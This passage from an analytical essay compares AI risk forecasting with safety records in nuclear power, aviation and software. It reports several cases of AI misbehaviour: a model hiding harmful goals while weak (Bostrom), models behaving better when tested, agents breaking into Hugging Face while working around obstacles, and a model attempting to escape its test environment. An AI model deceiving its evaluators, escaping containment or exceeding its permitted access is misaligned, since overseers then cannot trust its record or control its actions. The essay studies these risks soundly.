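They estimate α at about 0.55. An accident ten times as costly is then only about 3.5 times as rare, because 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5, so the rare giant accidents contribute more to expected damage than the common small ones. When α is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless something caps the damage, whereas it was finite in the case that worried Geer.

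In practice there must be a limit to how bad a nuclear accident can be, but nobody knows what it is. If nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, the expected cost is about $1.5 billion a year. If an accident ten times worse is possible, it is about $5.5 billion. The estimate therefore depends mostly on an event that nobody has seen. If harm from AI has a similar distribution, a falling incident rate will be a poor measure of total damage.

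Some accidents may not fit even this distribution. The four largest radiation releases form a cluster well above the rest, which Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette take as a sign that accidents grow out of control once they pass a threshold. This is plausible because a melting core can disable the equipment that would contain it. But their test used only 15 accidents, and their result for costs was weaker.

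### The dispute over the data

Sovacool's list came largely from searching English-language reports for phrases such as "nuclear power" near words such as "accident". Wheatley and Sornette later helped build a new database of about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, their 2018 paper with Kröger and colleagues, calls the new database "of much higher quality" than Sovacool's.

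Their conclusions changed too. In 2016 Wheatley called the risk of nuclear power "extremely high" in a University of Sussex news release. Two years later, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found that the risk of core damage at American reactors had fallen about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They put the expected cost of accidents at about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to that of renewable energy and well below that of fossil fuels. One member of the later team works at a Swiss nuclear plant, but Wheatley and Sornette worked on both studies, so a change in loyalties does not explain the difference well.

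The heavy tail remains in the better data, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima still dominating the total cost in the new database. The dispute is mainly about how often such accidents will happen. The 2015 study gave even odds of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, which *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, later changed to 60–150 years. The 2015 study also gave even odds of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, still lists only three significant accidents. This is only weak evidence against the model, because an event forecast at even odds often doesn't happen.

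### Why testing can't prove extreme safety

A long record without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance is 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

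Aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. According to Boeing, jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. At the 2025 rate, the world's whole jet fleet would need 38 years to fly three billion hours.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic version of this argument for software that people's lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, engineers would have to test a single copy for over a million years on average, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

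Butler and Finelli also rule out two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, but experiments cast doubt on that, and proving independence would take just as much testing.

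The software engineer Bev Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which describes the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". In a 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone with no other knowledge of a system that has never failed should give it only about even odds of running as long again without failing. If AI use doubles every year, next year's use will equal all the use so far. On that reasoning, a spotless record to date would give only about even odds of another spotless year. This is too pessimistic if people have other evidence of safety, but then most of their confidence comes from that evidence rather than from the record.

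AI has one advantage here because testers can run many copies of a model faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this can help. If a system makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. An AI company that ran 30 million realistic tasks without a disaster could claim that fewer than one in 10 million ends in disaster. But if customers ran a billion tasks a year, that bound would still allow up to 100 disasters a year. The claim fails if the tests don't resemble real use, if the model behaves better when it detects a test, or if the company replaces the model.

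### The argument that there is no second attempt

Some researchers think people might not survive the first catastrophic AI failure to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that engineers normally solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again, but if an AI system can kill everyone and its developers have misjudged its goals, they won't get another try. They also can't safely practise on a system that dangerous, so they have to rely on what they learned from weaker systems, which may behave differently. His claim is that people usually need retries to solve problems like this, not that the problem is impossible in principle.

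In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with harmful goals might behave well while it was weak enough for people to shut it down, because misbehaving early would defeat those goals. Its good record could then mislead developers into thinking it was safe.

Past records can mislead even without deception. A chatbot that can't hack will never break into a power grid, however many conversations it has, so those conversations don't test what a later model that can hack will do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers train AI models on data rather than designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict a new model's behaviour. The Reactor Safety Study had more to work from, because it could list a reactor's pumps and valves.

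Nor can careful calculation fully replace experience, because the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X in terms of whether the argument about it, A, is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. One in 1,000 may be too low for the chance of a flaw, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals.

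The same formula could have helped readers of the Reactor Safety Study. If they had allowed a 10% chance that the study had missed something important, and expected one melt in 500 reactor-years in that case, their overall estimate would have been about one in 4,100 instead of one in 20,000. The 10% and the one in 500 are invented, and the method's weakness is that it requires such guesses. Ord and colleagues also point out that the correction can lower an estimate, because an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain may be flawed too.

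Safety decisions can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which answers the objection that almost any project could be blocked by inventing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability. But these probabilities are judgements by people who disagree widely, not measurements.

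The no-second-attempt argument holds if its premises are true, and no safety record from another industry can refute it. But one premise is that a system will go from failures people can survive to one they can't, without enough warning in between. Nuclear power doesn't establish that premise. Its worst accidents were catastrophes for people nearby, but the industry survived and changed its reactors afterwards.

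### Reply one: near misses carry information

The NRC's precursor programme is the best example of learning about disasters that haven't happened. A precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if a few more things had gone wrong. In a simple example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, inspectors find that an emergency cooling pump has been broken for six months. Analysts then set the pump's chance of working to zero in the plant's risk model and calculate how much the risk of core damage rose.

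Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimate of the core-damage rate. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 100 precursors, each with a one in 1,000 chance of core damage, the estimate is 0.1 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000. The United States has had one core melt, but Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues' data include almost 350 US precursors. With that many events, they could detect an improvement that core melts alone could not show.

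They also made rough estimates for other regions. The figures below are per 10,000 reactor-years:

| Region | Expected from other precursors | Added by the major accidents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 1.1 | None |
| Eastern Europe | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima and a nearby plant) |

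In Eastern Europe, precursors alone suggest a high risk, although some of them may have come after Chernobyl. In the group of countries that includes Japan, precursors suggest that reactors were about as safe as in Western Europe, but the 2011 tsunami then caused almost nine times as much core damage as the precursors implied. Precursors are therefore good predictors of core damage from combinations of ordinary faults, but poor predictors of damage from a rare external shock that disables many systems together.

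The method also needs a model of what could have happened next. Even the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant precursors between 2000 and 2010. AI has no such accepted model. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI risk scenarios usually cover one type of risk and rarely trace the whole path from hazard to harm. The break-ins of 2026 may well have been precursors, but nobody can say whether the chance of one becoming a catastrophe was one in 100 or one in a billion.

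### Reply two: catastrophes pass through smaller failures

According to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, every major nuclear accident had a forerunner. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

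This is good evidence that supposedly unprecedented disasters often have precedents. But those precedents are much easier to pick out after the disaster. Rose and Sweeting cite more than 6,600 reports to the NRC between 1990 and 1992 of American plants not operating as designed, and only 107 of significant events. People also explain warnings away. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that a common response to an accident abroad is "we don't build our reactors that way".

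For AI, this reply is strongest when a catastrophe would require many steps, each of which could fail visibly. An AI system trying to take over computers around the world would probably have to break into many of them, and some owners would notice, as Hugging Face did. The reply is weakest against the system Bostrom describes, which would deliberately avoid small failures. Developers may also remove the visible failures without fixing their cause, the danger the MIRI engineer saw in training models to pass tests for deception.

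### Reply three: resilience can limit the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should prepare to withstand AI failures they can't predict, rather than rely on preventing them all. For example, better computer security and stronger screening of orders for dangerous biological material would help whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if they used none. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could create single points of failure. In their view, a capable AI system isn't automatically a powerful one, because people decide what it can control.

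Nuclear accidents support the case for resilience. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both had severe core damage. At Three Mile Island, a strong containment building kept nearly all the radiation inside, even though the operators didn't understand the accident while it was happening. The World Nuclear Association reports no harm to health. Chernobyl had no comparable building. The explosion killed two people, another 28 died of radiation poisoning within three months, and radioactive material spread across Europe.

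Resilience is less convincing against a superintelligent opponent because such an opponent, unlike a reactor, could plan ways around the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can avoid giving any system that much power, but this again relies on prevention. Resilience also takes years to build, and AI capabilities may grow faster than hospitals and power companies can replace old equipment.

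Several defences can also fail for the same reason. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so cooling failed at three reactors. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, one outside power line survived, and the operators saved all four reactors. Defences against a faulty AI model could fail together in the same way if they ran on copies of that model.

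## Comparing the cases: observations that would tell the two paths apart

Nuclear accidents became rarer, but the worst of them stayed enormous, so the nuclear record doesn't fully support either forecast. Most of the other records are mixed too. Comparing them shows which conditions accompanied improvement, and therefore which ones a forecaster should look for in AI.

### What the improving records have in common

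| Case | Adaptive adversary | Pace of change | Approval before use | Independent investigation | Liability | Exposure counted | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet accidents | No | Slow | Strict | Usual | Airlines, mostly insured | Yes | Rate and count fell |
| Hijacking | Yes | Slow | Passenger checks | Police | Prison for hijackers | Yes | Count fell steeply |
| Commercial software | Yes | Weeks or months | Mostly none | Rare | Vendors rarely pay | Poorly | Mixed; worse for firms |
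| Cars with human drivers | Rare | Years; software faster | Makers certify themselves | Some | Drivers and makers | Yes | Rate fell until about 2010 |
| Waymo's taxis | Rare | Months | State permit | Some | Operator | Yes | Rate low but flat |
| Medical devices | Rare | Months or years | Often by similarity | Rare | Makers, with limits | No | Unclear |
| Nuclear reactors | Rare | Slow | Strict | Regulators | Operators share costs | Yes | Fewer accidents, a few enormous |
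| AI models | Yes | Months | Mostly none | Rare | Courts still deciding | Partly | Rate probably falling, count rising |

Hijackings clearly became rarer, as did serious events in jet aviation and nuclear power. In all three cases, someone had to approve the equipment or check the passengers first, the equipment changed slowly, and people recorded how much it was used. Commercial software and AI mostly lack these conditions, although AI companies know how much people use their models and publish some of the figures.

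Whether a field faces attackers doesn't distinguish good safety records from bad ones. Aviation faces them, yet hijacking declined, and medical devices show no clear improvement even though hackers hardly ever hurt patients. Liability doesn't distinguish the records either, since studies of aviation found little sign that lawsuits made flying safer.

Counting exposure may not cause improvement. It helps engineers find problems, but people also need it to notice that a rate has fallen. Without a count of uses, medical devices could have become much safer per use and nobody would be able to show it.

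The table leaves out whether anyone can force a repair on every copy of a product, which may matter more than anything it includes. The FAA can do this for aircraft, and the US government did something similar in 1973 when it made every airline search its passengers, but nobody could make Equifax install an update.

Seven past cases are too few to isolate the causes, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. Jets and reactors have nearly identical rows, so comparing them can't show whether strict approval or slow change contributed more. The cases are also a poor sample of technologies in general, because people discuss them for their striking records.

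A case in which one condition changes while the rest stay the same would be more informative. The passenger searches of 1973 came close, though other measures began around the same time. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act could be another test from December 2027, because it adds security requirements while attackers and release schedules will probably stay much the same.

### Why a rising total says so little

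For now, watching whether total harm from AI keeps rising is almost useless for telling the software path from the aviation path, though it is the obvious test.

Fatal airline accidents per flight fell by about 9% a year over the last two decades of Boeing's data. New software vulnerabilities per internet user fell by about 7% a year in Jardine's figures for 2008–2014. If AI use doubles in a year, the number of AI incidents would be multiplied by 0.91 × 2 = 1.82 if the rate per use falls at aviation's pace, and by 0.93 × 2 = 1.86 if it falls at software's. No incident database is accurate enough to tell these apart. Reporting is also changing, as New York and Illinois will start requiring some reports in 2027.

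Seven other observations should distinguish the two paths better. The thresholds below are judgement calls that the past cases don't determine exactly. Their main purpose is to stop forecasters from deciding what counts as evidence after seeing it.

| Observation | Favours the aviation path | Favours the software path |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use, for one type of harm | Falls at least 10% a year for five years | Flat or rising for three years |
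| Serious incidents that repeat a known cause | Under a quarter | Over half, with no decline in three years |
| Cost to attack | Rises tenfold in two model generations, against the newest attacks | Rises only against old attacks |
| Time from discovery to a fix | 95% of copies in use within 30 days | A tenth of copies still faulty after a year |
| Worst losses | Losses above $100 million become rarer per use | They become more common per use |
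| Serious incidents independently investigated | Over half, within two years | Under a tenth |
| Insurers' terms | The same cover gets cheaper two years running | Exclusions spread and separate cover gets dearer |

### Harm per use

To measure harm per use, a forecaster has to choose one type of harm and keep its definition fixed, as Mengesha and colleagues did for chatbots and self-harm. More series like theirs may appear soon, since 80% of respondents said they would apply the method themselves when the team surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk.

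How long the trend lasts matters more than its direction. Both existing estimates for AI show harm per use falling much faster than 10% a year, but they cover only one or two years. An airline passenger's risk of dying halved about every decade for half a century, while American road deaths per mile stopped falling around 2010. A similar stall in AI while use was still growing would be strong evidence against the aviation path, and five more years of steep decline in harm per use, including for harms that involve an attacker, would be strong evidence against the software path.

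An average can also improve while the people at most risk become no safer. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but many teenagers use companion services such as Character.AI, which grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Companies can lower the average by adding AI to millions of trivial tasks, without preventing any harm.

### Do the same causes keep coming back?

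Aviation investigators try to prevent the cause of one crash from causing another. Software companies, however, often suffer breaches through flaws that already have a fix. To see which pattern AI follows, a forecaster could count how many of each year's serious AI incidents had a cause that someone had publicly identified at least three months earlier.

The AI Incident Database's "variant" category could help. It covers events with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to match new reports to old incidents automatically. But public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, so the method would often match news stories that sound alike even though the underlying faults could be quite different.

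The result also depends on how broadly someone defines a cause. If "the agent did something nobody asked for" counts as a cause, nearly every agent incident is a repeat. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists another unsolved question, whether one fault that hurts many people in separate deployments is one incident or many.

The share of incidents that repeat earlier causes can mislead even when it is measured well. If incidents with new causes fall from 50 to 10 a year and repeats fall from 50 to 20, the share of repeats rises from 50% to 67%, although both kinds have become much rarer. Reports of this share should therefore always include both counts.

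### Attack costs with old and new tools

Measuring how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards requires two tests. Running last year's attacks on this year's model shows whether the developer fixed known weaknesses, and running the best attacks available now shows whether defenders are getting ahead of attackers.

Suppose it cost $1,000 to break last year's model with last year's tools. Breaking the new model costs $20,000 with those same tools, but only $1,000 with this year's. That would be the software path, because the developer has learned a lot but attackers are no worse off. On the aviation path, breaking the new model would cost more than $1,000 even with this year's tools.

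Testers should also report the lowest price across all models that could give an attacker the same help, including open-weight ones, and should compare models at the same rate of mistaken refusals.

### How long known faults survive

Time to repair is probably the best early indicator, because it can be measured in months and without knowing the total amount of use. A repair should count as complete only when nearly every copy in use has a working fix. AI companies that run their own models do well on this measure. Anthropic deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, whereas a US review board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to last a decade. If most serious faults turned up in hosted models and developers fixed them within a month, that would count against the software path. If agents built on downloaded models became common and kept their old faults, that would count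 against the aviation path.

It can be hard to decide when to start and stop timing a company's response to an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company could give the date of the repair and another the date the harm stopped. A company that looks less hard for faults will also seem faster, because it finds them later and starts timing then. Automated monitoring doesn't solve this. In one study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

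A repair can fail, as Waymo's update for handling school buses apparently did, so testers should replay the original incident before they record how long the repair took.

Some faults can't be repaired at the source, so the best available measure is how quickly others can limit the damage. Abraham and colleagues found that their estimate of deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after the broader declarations and laws of 2022–2024. They think this is because a platform can stop a fake from spreading, while most laws can't reach thousands of anonymous users. This is only a comparison of dates, so something else may have caused the fall.

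### The worst losses

A forecaster might expect record losses to mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if incidents are no more severe on average. If losses follow a power law with exponent α, as the costs of nuclear accidents seem to, the largest of n losses typically grows in proportion to:

n^(1/α)

Ten times as many incidents make the largest loss about ten times as big if α is 1, and about 66 times as big if α is 0.55, the estimate for nuclear accidents. More use alone can therefore produce a new record loss, so a record is weak evidence of any other change.

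A better measure is the number of inflation-adjusted losses above a fixed amount, divided by use. If there were two losses above $100 million in a billion agent tasks, and then ten in the next ten billion, the rate would have halved. Losses should count in the year of the failure, because lawsuits can take many years to settle.

Even this measure will be slow to tell the two paths apart, since there may be only a few such losses in a decade. A few years without one is weak evidence for the aviation path because, by the rule of three, so short a record can't rule out a substantial underlying rate. A single loss larger than all the earlier ones combined would be strong evidence that a falling incident rate isn't a good guide to total harm.

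### Investigations and insurers' terms

Very few AI failures get anything like an air-crash investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that developers or deployers responded to only 5.8% of the entries added to the AI Incident Database since editors began tagging responses in 2023, and a response can be as little as a public acknowledgement. Knowing who was responsible did not help much, since many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses.

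Richards and colleagues also give an example of what a proper investigation can add. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, official investigators published detailed reports. A researcher later used these and news coverage to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. They say most incidents in the database have no such reports.

An investigation should count as independent only if the investigators choose their own questions and have access to the records and staff they need. By that standard, the three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack would not qualify. In November 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI failures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board with the power to demand evidence would move AI closer to the aviation path.

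But this observation deserves less weight than a change in harm, because investigations are only a means to safety, and the share of accident reports a region completes is a poor guide to how safe its airlines are. Companies could also raise the share of serious incidents investigated by calling fewer incidents serious.

Insurers' terms are useful evidence because insurers lose money if they are wrong. The early signs resemble the record of software. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares them with insurers' discovery about twenty years ago that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses nobody had priced. Insurers excluded those losses and built a large market in separate cyber policies. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By August more insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk (Jergler,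 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In November *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) described a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents.

The exclusions are weaker evidence for the software path than they look, because insurers could reasonably exclude AI risks before knowing whether they are large. Insurers have few past claims to go on. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh described claims so far as very limited. A single failure could also cause many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims.

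The price of identical cover for similar customers would be more informative once insurers have several years of claims. Competition and court decisions about liability also affect prices, so a forecaster should compare AI cover with other business insurance in the same year. If AI cover got cheaper while other business insurance did not, that would be decent evidence for the aviation path.

### When more reports are a good sign

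In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to make models misbehave. Companies run at least hundreds of thousands of these tests. If a model misbehaves in 5% of 400,000 runs, that gives 20,000 cases, and a company that doubles its testing will find twice as many even if its models are no worse.

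An increase in near-miss reports is a good sign if serious incidents per use are steady or falling, because people are probably finding problems earlier. It is a bad sign if serious incidents are rising too, or if the same near miss keeps happening. A sudden drop in reports can also be a bad sign, since people may have stopped looking or become afraid to report.

Failure counts are much more useful when a company also publishes the number of tests. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of experimental runs where it couldn't complete the task any other way. That rate doesn't predict ordinary behaviour, but Anthropic can repeat the same experiment on the next model. How a company responds also matters. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards, which is closer to grounding an aircraft than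 to what software vendors usually do.

AI still has no widely used system for collecting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and the reporting laws mostly cover harm that has already happened.

### Forecasting with both paths

It is better to give each path a probability and update it using Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives than to choose one path. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

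Suppose the two paths start at equal odds. The forecaster decides in advance that there is an 80% chance of seeing mostly repeated causes next year on the software path, and a 30% chance on the aviation path. If that is what happens, the probability of the software path becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

Now suppose the question is whether the number of harmful events will be lower in 2030 than today. The forecaster thinks the chance is 10% on the software path and 60% on the aviation path. The blended forecast is:

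0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 24%

Before the observation it would have been 35%. If the forecaster had instead seen only a rising total, which has a probability of 95% on the software path and 85% on the other, the probability of the software path would have risen only from 50% to 53%.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who began with an 80% probability of the software path would now forecast about 14%, while someone who began with 20% would forecast 40%. More observations will bring the two forecasts closer together, but only if the observations are reasonably independent. Two independent observations as strong as the first would raise the probability of the software path from 50% to 88%. But if insurers raised prices only because of the same repeated incidents, the second observation would add almost nothing, and the probability would remain about 73%.

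The hardest part is choosing the 80% and the 30%. Forecasters can choose more honestly if they write the numbers down beforehand and make many small forecasts, as Roth and Tolbert's work suggests. If one path keeps giving better predictions of next year's repair times and attack costs, it deserves more weight. Forecasters should also keep some probability for a future that looks like neither path.

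### Extrapolating past counts

A simpler approach is to extrapolate from past incidents. Participants in a forecasting hackathon did this with the AI Incident Database and predicted 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which here multiplies the expected total by a constant factor each year. They let that factor change around 2021, when recorded incidents began to surge, and gave recent years more weight. They used a second model to divide the total among types of harm and ran many simulations to get the range.

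They also tested the method by using data from earlier years to predict 2022–2024. It did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents jumped. The method's forecast is close to what simple compounding gives. Booth reports that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply them by 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

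This model could predict the number of database entries well, but, as its makers acknowledge, it doesn't forecast harm. One person compiled about half of the reports, and the model assumes that growth never levels off. It also leaves out exposure, so a new safeguard or a slowdown in use can't change the prediction until it affects the count.

A correct prediction also would not settle which path AI is on. If harm per use fell by 9% a year, as in aviation, it would be at about 62% of its starting level after five years. If use grew 12-fold over the same period, there would still be roughly 7.5 times as many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that incident forecasting is well established in aviation and epidemiology but still at an early stage for AI.

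### Separate forecasts for separate harms

A single forecast for all AI harm may be a mistake because the mix of incidents is changing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of recorded incidents that someone caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the tracker's incidents.

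Malfunctions can become a smaller share of incidents even as their number rises. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If, hypothetically, malfunctions made up 50% of the first total and 35% of the second, their number would have risen from about 117 to 127. Still, the falling share is what one would expect if developers were getting better at fixing ordinary faults while criminals found new uses for the same tools.

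Counting malfunctions and misuse together can hide a rise in losses. Suppose malfunctions are 70 of every 100 incidents but cause only 20% of the losses, and misuse causes the rest. If malfunctions then halve and misuse doubles, with the average loss per incident of each type unchanged, the number of incidents falls from 100 to 95 while total losses rise by 70%.

For malfunctions, such as wrong medical advice, the base rate from engineered systems is a reasonable starting point, but the software path should also get substantial weight because AI lacks aviation's approvals and investigations. Suppose the software path has a 40% probability, and the chance that malfunctions will be less common by 2030 is 10% on that path and 60% on the engineered-systems path, the same illustrative figures as before. The overall probability that they will be less common is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 40%.

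Forecasts of deliberate misuse should usually start from the software base rate, with an 80% probability of the software path and 20% of the aircraft path. The probability of the aircraft path might be somewhat higher for misuse of hosted models, since hijacking is the closer precedent there.

The agent break-ins of 2026 have features of both groups. No person wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was a malfunction. But the agents looked for ways around obstacles, as a human attacker would, and blocking one route might only have sent them to another. The aviation record is a poor guide to malfunctions of this kind, and more malfunctions may be like this as agents become more capable.

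First-of-kind failures have no base rate, so they need a separate estimate based on near misses, models of how a disaster could unfold, and expert judgement expressed as a wide range. Averaging them into the other forecasts would give them a probability that no past case supports, and leaving them out would treat their probability as zero.
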